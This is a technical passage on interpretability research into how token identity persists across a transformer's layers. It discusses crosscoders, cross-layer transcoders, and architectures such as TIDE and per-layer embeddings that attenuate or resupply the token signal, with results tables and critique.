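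The crosscoder loss doesn't compare a latent's decoder directions at different layers, so a single latent can follow the quarter turn described in the first section without an added penalty. A crosscoder therefore uses the activation criterion of sameness, whereas the shared dictionary of Yun and colleagues requires the same direction at every layer.

### Which layers a latent may read

Crosscoders come in three main forms.

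| Form | Each latent reads | Each latent reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | all layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and later ones |
| Strictly causal | one layer | only what the model computes after that point, such as MLP outputs |

An acausal latent can use the state at layer 15 to reconstruct the state at layer 3, even though the model computes layer 3 first. This is acceptable for describing the states, but causal crosscoders follow the model's order of computation, so they are better suited to tracing how one latent affects another.

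In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released weakly causal crosscoders for the Gemma 3 models, each covering four layers between 25% and 85% of the way through the network. To save training time, they started from SAEs for individual layers. Simply joining these dictionaries produced redundant latents, because several layers had a latent for roughly the same concept. So for each latent they kept, they excluded the later latents whose encoder directions best matched its decoder direction.

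The redundancy is informal evidence that many latents persist. But this filter detects only latents that keep roughly the same direction, so a latent that rotated between two layers could remain in the dictionary as a duplicate. McDougall and colleagues still list matching persistent latents across adjacent layers as an open problem.

### Results from an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. It also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model's states at a given error. However, at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

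The compute figure gives a rough idea of how much the layers share. A training step for a crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much compute as one for 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each. If every latent were present at all 18 layers, the two methods would need about the same compute, whereas if every latent belonged to one layer, the crosscoder would need $18F$ latents and 18 times the compute. A factor of two is much closer to complete sharing. This estimate ignores differences in how easily the two methods train. It also measures sharing as correlation between layers, which blocks can produce either by rewriting a signal or by leaving it unchanged.

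Lindsey and colleagues then plotted the decoder norms of 50 random latents by layer. Most norms peaked at a particular layer and declined on both sides of it, more often gradually than suddenly. Many latents had a substantial norm at most or all layers.

They also restricted each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved fairly steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and the improvement was not concentrated at any particular width. This is consistent with a mixture of latents that span many different numbers of layers.

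The weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents to match the acausal one. This restriction should have little effect on a latent for the input token, because the token's identity is available at the first layer. The increase probably comes from latents that form gradually, because a single layer can't fully predict their early and late forms.

Most latents' decoder directions also drifted substantially across layers, even between layers where the norm stayed high, though they remained much more similar than expected by chance. In one example the direction drifted about as quickly as the norm faded, in another it was fairly stable, and in a third the latent persisted throughout the model while its direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the skip connections do not just passively relay these latents.

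*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites the same work as suggesting that the model represents certain latents consistently across layers instead of recomputing them at each one. The drift makes this hard to accept as a general description. The crosscoder gives each latent a single activation for all layers, so a latent can activate consistently even while blocks keep changing the vector that represents it.

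### Fading and drift in an embedding

Before training, Lindsey and colleagues normalised the states of each layer separately. The decoder norms therefore measure a latent's size relative to the residual stream, which usually grows with depth. Suppose the stream's norm grows fourfold between an early and a late layer, and a token's embedding is (1, 0). The table shows the decoder that a lexical latent for this token would have at the late layer. The token's vector means everything in the state that accompanies the token, including what blocks add in response to it.

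| What the blocks do | Token's vector at the late layer | Decoder norm relative to the early layer | Cosine with the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Amplify it along the embedding | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Add a weak copy in a new direction | (1, 1) | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Add a strong copy in a new direction | (1, 4) | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Replace it with a strong copy | (0, 4) | 1 | 0 |

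The direct path therefore predicts a gradual fade after the peak, even if nothing is erased. If a latent keeps its norm while the stream grows, the blocks must be reinforcing it. Drift doesn't show that the original embedding is gone, because in the fourth case the whole embedding is still there even though the decoder points mostly elsewhere.

To distinguish the last two cases, one could undo the normalisation and project a lexical latent's decoder vectors onto the token's embedding. The projection would stay at the embedding's full length in the fourth case and fall to zero in the fifth. Lindsey and colleagues do not analyse lexical latents separately, so we can't tell from their results how far latents for individual tokens drift, or which of these cases is most common.

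### Before and after an MLP block

The MLP block is one likely source of drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the state before an MLP block and the output the block adds to it. The encoder received only the state, while the decoders reconstructed both. The latents fell into three clear groups based on the relative lengths of their two decoder vectors: those found only in the state, those found only in the MLP output, and those shared by both.

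The block computes the latents found only in its output. One of them responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs are latents that each respond to one of these words in certain contexts, so here the block turns signals about specific words into a more general signal.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the decoder directions of shared latents before and after an MLP block, using latents with 30% to 70% of their relative decoder norm in the MLP output. The two directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied widely. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks relay many latents without nonlinear modification, but along a different axis.

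If this also applies to tokens, an embedding could stay in the stream unchanged while copies of it accumulate in other directions. If the copies were as long as the embedding and at right angles to it and to one another, they would dilute it just as unrelated outputs do. With eight such copies, the token's whole vector would have a cosine of only 0.33 with its embedding. Later blocks could read any of the copies, so there would be little reason for the model to keep using the original.

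For a lexical latent, it is hard to tell whether the relay is linear, because a block that detects the token and writes a new vector for it would look the same as a linear relay. The linear transport maps have the same problem.

Separate evidence suggests that MLP blocks relay some latents linearly. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. When McDougall and colleagues added a learned linear map from input to output, their transcoders reconstructed the output better for a given number of active latents. They describe the map as a way to capture latents that a block carries through directly, for example by rotating them. The improvement doesn't show whether these include token latents.

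*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applied acausal crosscoders to a small model trained on children's stories. At a typical MLP neuron, the most influential latent supplied only about 30% of the total input, measured by absolute size. Keeping only that latent at each neuron in the middle layer preserved about 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. How a block processes a token's latent may therefore depend heavily on which other latents are active, at least in a model of this size.

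### How many layers does a latent depend on?

Decoder norms show where a latent helps to reconstruct the state, but not which layers determine its activation. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately. Their norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest one:

$$c_i^{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|}{\max_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|}.$$

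For functional coherence, they set one layer's state to zero in the crosscoder's input and measure the average relative change in the latent's activation:

$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right], \qquad c_i^{\mathrm{func}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Both measures range from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to the number of layers.

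Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight middle layers in each of four models. In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7, but average functional coherence was only about 2. The typical latent therefore had decoder vectors of similar length at nearly all eight layers, while its activation depended on about two of them. Demou and colleagues see this as a failure of standard crosscoders to learn latents that really span layers.

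### A crosscoder with shared factors and masked layers

Demou and colleagues blame two features of the design. A standard crosscoder has independent weights for every layer, so nothing connects a latent's behaviour at one layer with its behaviour at another. The loss also doesn't penalise a latent for depending on a single layer.

Their alternative, fmxcoder, addresses the first problem by building the weights from shared factors. The encoder weight for dimension $j$ of the state, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$ is

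$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(G_j^{(1)} G_i^{(2)} G_\ell^{(3)}\big),$$

the trace of a product of three small matrices. One matrix belongs to the dimension, one to the latent and one to the layer. All latents share the layer matrices, so an update that changes how one latent uses a layer also affects the others. The decoder has the same structure.

To address the second problem, they hide each layer's state from the encoder with 5% probability during training, but still require the crosscoder to reconstruct all eight layers. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden. In Pythia-410M, combining this masking with factorisation roughly doubled functional coherence, while factorisation alone left it at about 2.

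The table gives average F1 scores on six classification tasks, such as recognising a news topic or a programming language from the latents' activations. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
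| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorised versions also had roughly 25% to 50% lower reconstruction error than standard crosscoders. But masking made both the scores and the reconstruction worse in most cases, sometimes substantially. In Pythia-410M, the version with the best score had a functional coherence of only about 2. The improvement must therefore come mainly from the shared factors, not from reading more layers.

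Demou and colleagues also had a language model classify each of the 16,384 latents. With both changes, the number of latents that responded to a shared meaning rose from 128–405 per model to 1,195–3,319. The number that responded to surface patterns rose in three of the four models and fell in Gemma-2-2B, from 6,624 to 4,153. Surface latents remained the larger group in all four models. These results come from one training run per version, and Demou and colleagues caution that the language model did not always reliably separate meaning from grammar.

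### Does reading one layer count against persistence?

In Gemma-2-2B, the latents with the highest functional coherence included one for US states and cities (6.9) and one for words such as "regret" and "despise" (7.0). A latent for digits and one for closing brackets each scored 1.0. These examples come from the two extremes, but they suggest that latents for surface forms depend on the fewest layers, which seems to conflict with the idea that token identity persists.

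It need not, because functional coherence measures where a latent reads, not where its signal is present. The quarter turn makes this clear. Token A has the state (1, 0) at the first layer and (0, 1) at the second, while token B has the negatives of these vectors. Consider two encoders with no bias:

| Encoder at the first layer | Encoder at the second layer | Activation for A | Activation for B | Functional coherence |
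|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (½, 0) | (0, ½) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both encoders produce the same activations, so with the same decoders they have the same loss. With either encoder, the token is equally readable at both layers. If the signal is already clear at one layer, reading it at the other layer too adds nothing. Weakly causal crosscoders are the extreme case, since every latent reads one layer and has a functional coherence of 1 by design, yet they are meant to follow latents through later layers.

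High functional coherence doesn't prove persistence either. A latent might activate only when it reads the token "bank" from one layer and a financial topic from another. Its functional coherence would be 2 even if neither signal were present at both layers.

The two measures differ for the digit detector. Its activation depends on only one of the eight layers, but its norm coherence is 5.8, so its decoder vectors have substantial length at several. Something that accompanies digits is therefore present well beyond the layer that activates the latent.

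However, this latent comes from the version with masking, which should have favored reading more layers. A latent that reads one layer loses its whole activation 5% of the time, so its expected squared error is 5% of its squared activation. For a latent that reads eight layers equally, the expected error is only about 0.8%. If the digit signal were equally clear at all eight layers, the encoder should therefore have read it from all of them.

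There are several possible reasons why it didn't. Digits may be much easier to read at one layer than at the others, which would fit the earlier finding that probes identify tokens least accurately in the middle of the network. The pressure from masking may also have been too weak, or different digit latents may have read different layers and compensated for one another. One could test whether the signal persists by training a separate encoder at each layer to predict the digit latent's activation. Similar accuracy at all eight layers would mean that the signal persists in readable form, regardless of the original functional coherence.

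### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder on the residual stream can't separate what blocks write from what the skip connections carry, because both are part of the state. Cross-layer transcoders reconstruct only the MLP outputs. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the latents at layer $k$ read the residual stream at that layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one:

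$$z_k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(\tilde{x}_k W_{\mathrm{enc}}^k), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} z_k W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}.$$

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Here $\tilde{x}_k$ is the input state of the MLP block at layer $k$, and $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$.

Suppose the MLP blocks at layers 1, 5 and 9 all write a vector in response to "Copenhagen". Separate transcoders need a latent at each of these layers, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one latent at layer 1 with three decoder vectors. The skip connections carry the token's embedding outside the transcoder's dictionary, so a latent that writes to late MLP outputs is evidence that the MLPs at those layers add a vector to the residual stream, not just that the embedding persists.

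Ameisen and colleagues found a real case of this kind. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. Their cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into latents at layer 1. In a pair of graphs for a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input embeddings to the output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

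The shorter path may leave out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues observed that the Copenhagen latents also activate a Denmark latent, after which the city and country latents reinforce one another. The cross-layer version omits this exchange and attributes the later MLP outputs to the first Copenhagen latents. It can therefore show that an early token signal predicts those outputs while misrepresenting how the model produces them.

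*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a small model with a known Boolean computation. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of separate one-step effects, which produces the same behaviour through a different mechanism. The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* may contribute to this in larger models. It joins a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and uses that vector's length. Lindsey and colleagues rejected this option for crosscoders because it reduces the penalty for spreading a latent across layers. The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* also levels off at high values, so a strongly active latent can write to more layers with almost no increase in the penalty.

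Interventions provide some support for the method, mostly over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues changed latents in the replacement model, which uses the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks, and made corresponding changes in the original 18-layer model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed considerably more after further layers. Claims that an early token latent explains an MLP output many layers away are therefore among the least secure.

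In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to trace what makes concepts such as toxicity readable in Gemma-2-2B. They found a core group of latents that become active early and persist through the network. But an early latent in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to every later MLP output, so it can help explain a later layer's state even if its original vector didn't survive to that layer.

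### Do late latents read the embedding directly?

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues build from cross-layer transcoders, can in principle answer this for individual prompts. Their nodes include the input embeddings, active latents, reconstruction errors and output logits. Each edge gives one node's direct contribution to another, excluding effects that pass through other latents. To make these contributions linear, the method fixes the attention weights and normalisation scaling at their values for that prompt. A latent's incoming edges then add up to its score before the threshold.

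For an embedding $e_t$ and a latent with encoder direction $w_i$ at the same position, the contribution along the direct path is

$$e_t \cdot w_i,$$

apart from any scaling of the latent's input. This is the encoder–embedding projection that Liu and Deng used, but for one token in one prompt. A strong contribution to a late latent would show that the latent reads what remains of the original embedding. It would also show how important that embedding is compared with everything the blocks have added.

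An edge from an embedding to a late latent usually combines the contribution that passes through the residual stream alone with others, including signals that attention heads copied, possibly from the same position. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that a direct effect in these graphs may pass through the residual stream alone or through attention as well. A direct edge is therefore not enough to establish that the signal passed through the residual stream alone.

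The published examples with the clearest long-range token connections all involve attention. In a multiple-choice question, Ameisen and colleagues found a direct pathway from the token "B" in the list of options to the answer "B". At least one attention head must have carried the signal, because it had to move to a later position. In another prompt, token-level latents for "Sally" had direct edges to the name's logit and to later latents that promote the name. Those edges also cross positions, and they start from latents rather than the embedding.

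Ameisen and colleagues do not count the edges from embeddings to late latents, and pruning can remove any that have little influence on the output. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each input token on every active latent, so researchers could use it to count these edges before pruning. They would need to keep only edges within one position and subtract the contributions of attention. Liu and Deng found that hardly any SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B match input embeddings after the first third of the network, so we expect few strong edges of this kind in its later layers. Latents that respond to a token in those layers would instead get most of their signal from copies that earlier blocks wrote.

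## Does more or less token signal in deep layers improve a model?

Researchers have improved small models both by reducing the token signal in deep layers and by increasing it. Weakening the skip connections that carry the input token forward raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Giving every layer fresh information about the token helped more, especially with rare tokens, but added as many as several billion parameters.

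The two changes address opposite concerns. Lys and colleagues point out that the state at each position starts as the current token's embedding and has to end as a prediction of the next token, yet the skip connections keep carrying the current token forward. They accept that the current token helps with local patterns, but expect it to interfere when the prediction depends on words further back. Jaiswal and colleagues worry that later layers have too little information about the token, because the model looks up its index only once and those layers have to rely on whatever remains in the state.

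### Attenuating the residual stream

Lys and colleagues scale down the incoming state before adding a layer's output:

$$x_\ell = \alpha_\ell\, x_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{\ell-1})).$$

Here $F_\ell$ is everything layer $\ell$ adds, and $\alpha_\ell = 1$ gives the ordinary model. Setting $\alpha_\ell$ to zero removes the skip connection, which is also the most stable route for gradients during training. Training suffered when the researchers tried this, so they kept $\alpha_\ell$ above zero.

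If several layers attenuate, their factors multiply. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$x_L = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{L} \alpha_k\Big) e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{L} \alpha_j\Big) F_k.$$

If each of 12 layers multiplies the residual stream by 0.9 before adding its output, the embedding keeps 28% of its length, the output of layer 6 keeps 53% and the output of layer 12 keeps all of it. Attenuation shrinks the embedding most because it is the oldest term. The same repeated multiplication occurs in Hyper-Connections, a design with several parallel residual streams that mix at every layer. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) note in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that the product of the mixing matrices can make states grow or decay rapidly, which is why later versions constrain these matrices.

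An ordinary pre-norm model can get the same effect without attenuation. Let $A_\ell$ be the product of the factors up to layer $\ell$, and let $y_\ell = x_\ell / A_\ell$. Then

$$y_\ell = y_{\ell-1} + \frac{F_\ell}{A_\ell}.$$

Blocks normalise their input, so dividing the state by a constant doesn't change what they compute. A model with fixed attenuation is therefore equivalent to an ordinary model whose later layers write larger outputs. A factor of 0.957 at every layer corresponds to outputs that grow by 4.5% per layer, about the rate that Heimersheim and Turner found in GPT2-XL. Fixed attenuation may make a good solution easier to find in training, but it doesn't let the model compute anything an ordinary model can't.

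Lys and colleagues tested attenuation in 12-layer, GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. In the fixed version, they attenuated one layer at a time. Attenuating the first layer worked best, followed by the last. In the learned version, a gate controlled where to attenuate. It started with equal weight on all 12 layers, and training moved nearly all the weight to the last layer. The table shows the baseline's accuracy on four texts and how many percentage points each version added.

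| Text | Baseline accuracy | Gain from fixed attenuation | Gain from learned attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 28.46 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| LAMBADA | 32.99 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| OpenWebText | 34.74 | +0.10 | +0.76 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.87 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

Lys and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so some of these small gains could be chance, although all eight are positive.

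The first-layer result supports their diagnosis better than the last-layer result. Attenuating the first layer scales down only the token's embedding and the position vector. At the last layer, attenuation scales down the embedding and the outputs of the first 11 layers by the same factor, which gives the last layer's output more weight. The learned gate's success is therefore weak evidence that the input token in particular was causing the problem.

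Tied embeddings may also matter, because they create a specific training pressure to weaken the direct path. If the test models tie their embeddings, as GPT-2 does, the benefit may not carry over to untied models.

### Supplying the token again at every layer

Jaiswal and colleagues designed their architecture, TIDE, partly to help with rare tokens, whose embeddings get little training. By their estimate, a token that occurs once in the WikiText-103 training text would occur about 1,660 times in 200 billion training tokens, while the most common ones would occur about 1.7 billion times. TIDE works in four steps:

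1. The model looks up the token in $K$ extra tables, each of which has its own vector for every vocabulary item, and normalises the results. It does this once, and all layers share the resulting memory vectors $M_1(t), \dots, M_K(t)$.
2. In each layer, after the attention block, a small linear router reads the normalised state and computes $K + 1$ weights that sum to one.
3. The first $K$ weights multiply the memory vectors. The last weight belongs to a null option, a vector of zeros, which lets the router turn the memory down.
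4. The model adds the weighted sum to the residual stream, alongside the MLP output.

In symbols, a layer computes

$$w_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde{x}_\ell)\, W_r^\ell\big), \qquad x_\ell = \tilde{x}_\ell + m_\ell + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_{\ell,i}\, M_i(t).$$

The memory vectors depend only on the token's index. Those for "1847" and "1851" can therefore be far apart even where the two states are nearly identical. Unrolling the layers as before adds a second token term to the residual stream:

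$$x_L = e_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{\ell,i}\Big) M_i(t).$$

The embedding always enters this sum with a coefficient of one, but the routers set the size of the new term according to the context.

The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter model. The parameter counts come from the size of each embedding table, which holds 128,256 vectors of 2,048 numbers.

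| Extra tables | Extra parameters | Average accuracy on eight tasks | Milliseconds per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 61.4 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 billion | 62.6 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 2.1 billion | 63.0 | 12.7 |
| 16 | 4.2 billion | 63.3 | 12.9 |
| 24 | 6.3 billion | 63.7 | 13.4 |

With eight tables, the average also rose from 59.7 to 60.7 at 750 million parameters and from 67.2 to 68.3 at three billion. At one billion parameters, more than half of the gain from eight tables comes from one task, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. The 750-million-parameter model got slightly worse at BoolQ, so the one-billion-parameter model's gain on that task may not be reliable.

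Prediction improves most for rare tokens. Jaiswal and colleagues sorted vocabulary items into ten equal groups by frequency. With eight tables, the cross-entropy loss fell by 0.70 on the rarest group and by 0.07 on the most common. Two tables gave about 55% of the rare-token improvement that 24 tables gave.

Jaiswal and colleagues attribute this to a $K$-fold increase in the training signal, since each occurrence of a token updates $K$ tables. But each table still gets an update only when the token occurs, and the total is larger because there are more parameters to update. Their analysis also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas they trained with Adam, which largely cancels differences in gradient size. Extra capacity for each token seems a simpler explanation.

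It is also unclear how much the deep layers need the new signal. Jaiswal and colleagues removed the memory vectors from one layer at a time in the model with 24 tables. Removing them from the first layer raised perplexity more than tenfold, and removing them from the second raised it by 8% to 13%. Removing them from any one of the fifth to thirteenth layers raised it by less than about 2%, but the increase peaked again just after the thirteenth. They conclude that the early signal persists for several layers and then needs refreshing.

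Much of TIDE's benefit could therefore come from a richer input embedding. Single-layer removals can't settle this, because the neighbouring layers still supply the same vectors. Removing the memory from all deep layers at once would test this better, and training a model that adds it only in the first layer would be better still.

### Per-layer embeddings

Google has used a related design, per-layer embeddings, in released models since Gemma 3n in 2025. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n*, they greatly improve quality without using more of an accelerator's fast memory, because a device can keep the embedding tables elsewhere. They account for 2.8 billion of the 8 billion parameters in Gemma 4 E4B (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

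Each layer has its own table, with a vector of 256 numbers for every vocabulary item. Raschka, in *per layer embeddings*, explains that the model adds a linear projection of the ordinary embedding to this vector. If $p_{t,\ell}$ is the result and $x'_\ell$ is the state after the attention and MLP blocks, the layer then computes

$$x_\ell = x'_\ell + \mathrm{Norm}\Big(\big(\mathrm{GELU}(x'_\ell W_g^\ell) \odot p_{t,\ell}\big) W_o^\ell\Big).$$

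GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the state acts as a gate that strengthens or weakens each entry of the token's vector. TIDE's routers can only scale each vector as a whole before adding it.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization*, tested whether Gemma 4 E4B uses the token-specific part of these tables by replacing every vector with the average for its layer, so all tokens received the same vector in each layer. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 43.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 56.9% to 23.0%, about chance, on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions.

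This is strong evidence of use, in the sense of the first section, since it shows that later layers depend on receiving the token's identity again. It doesn't show that the tables improved the model, because a model trained without them would have learned to compensate. Raschka remarks that outsiders have to take Google's word for the benefit.

### Token signal or extra parameters?

An ideal control would add the same number of parameters and as much computation without giving deep layers access to the token's index. None of these experiments quite does this, though several partly separate the effect of the token signal from that of the added parameters.

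*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) adapts a Gemma 4 model to represent text, images and video as vectors for search and comparison. One version kept the per-layer lookup tables. The other replaced them with a linear projection of the ordinary input embedding at each layer, so every layer still received the token signal without the tables' parameters. The version without tables scored slightly higher on a benchmark of images, video and documents (55.46 compared with 55.07), with similar improvements on text. The tables were therefore unnecessary in this model. However, the model doesn't predict next tokens, and the comparison has no version without any per-layer input, so we can't tell how much the repeated signal itself contributed.

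The compression results of Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They replaced the 42 vectors for each token with a single 161-byte code, which each layer decodes with its own linear map and offset. This made the tables about 100 times smaller, yet the model kept 97.8% of its performance across seven benchmarks. When they used the same amount of storage for separate codes for each layer, it kept only 79.3%. The layers therefore seem to use mostly one shared description of the token, which each layer decodes differently. The large tables may still have made that description easier to learn.

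Another comparison holds the parameters fixed and changes how the token information enters. Many current MLP blocks compute two projections of the state, multiply them entry by entry and project the result back. One of the two, the gate, passes through a nonlinear function first. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced the other, the up-projection, with a lookup by token:

$$m_\ell = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(x W_g^\ell) \odot U_\ell[t]\big) W_d^\ell.$$

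Here $x$ is the block's normalised input, $U_\ell[t]$ is the token's vector at that layer and SiLU is another smooth function. In models with 350 million and one billion parameters, this improved accuracy by up to 3 to 4 points over ordinary models, although it removes about a third of the MLP's matrix computation. Replacing the gate instead, with a table of the same size, made the model worse. Token information therefore helped when the state selected from it, but not when it replaced the gate.

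Sadhukhan and colleagues also showed that these vectors carry facts about their tokens. They left the text "Country: Spain" unchanged but replaced the vectors for "Spain" with those for "Germany", and the model named Berlin as the capital instead of Madrid.

For a comparison with equal total parameters, they used hash layers, which assign each token to an MLP block by its index. But this also brings the token's identity back in deep layers, so hash layers can't serve as a control without it. *L³* (2026) comes closer to such a control. It compares models that have one or two added token-lookup layers with equally sparse mixture-of-experts models, in which a router typically chooses MLP blocks based on the state. The lookup models were generally more efficient, but the two designs also expand different parts of the network, so the token's index may not be the only reason.

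Lower loss doesn't always mean better performance on tasks. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with 51 billion parameters in lookup tables, which it indexes by short sequences of tokens and uses at a single early layer. Enlarging the tables' vocabulary kept lowering the loss, but benchmark accuracy levelled off.

### Do the two diagnoses conflict?

The two diagnoses conflict only if they are about the same signal. Attenuating the first layer weakens the embedding, which is a fixed vector. TIDE adds other vectors, which mostly point in different directions from the embedding. The average cosine between a token's embedding and its memory vector was between 0.01 and 0.35, depending on the table. A model could therefore benefit from both a weaker embedding and more information about the token in other directions.

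TIDE's routers also learned to limit the signal. In the last layer, they gave the null option 89% of the weight for the most common tokens but only 53% for the rarest. The model therefore adds little information about common tokens just before the prediction, which fits Lys and colleagues' concern about interference. For rare tokens, the memory vectors still get almost half of the weight, so removing token information from late layers for all tokens would probably harm the model.

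Neither paper tests the other's change. One could test whether the two gains add up by training four models: one with the embedding attenuated, one with memory tables, one with both, and one with neither.

The Qwen Team tested a more general form of selection at a larger scale. Their Gated Residual design aims to keep later outputs from overwhelming earlier ones. The residual stream has four parallel branches, and each block reads them through a gate that the model computes from the current state, with a separate weight for every dimension of every branch. Nothing attenuates the branches themselves, so a gate can filter out old information for one block without erasing it for later blocks.

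In a 25-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 560 billion tokens, this lowered the loss from 1.617 to 1.590 and raised the average over nine benchmarks from 50.9 to 54.7. A related design with four branches but fixed weights reached a loss of 1.596 and an average of 52.5, which suggests that much of the benchmark gain depends on letting the state control the selection. One branch preserved early attention outputs across many layers, while the other three carried mostly local information. The Qwen Team traced block outputs, not the token embedding, so it is unknown whether the embedding itself benefits from such a branch.
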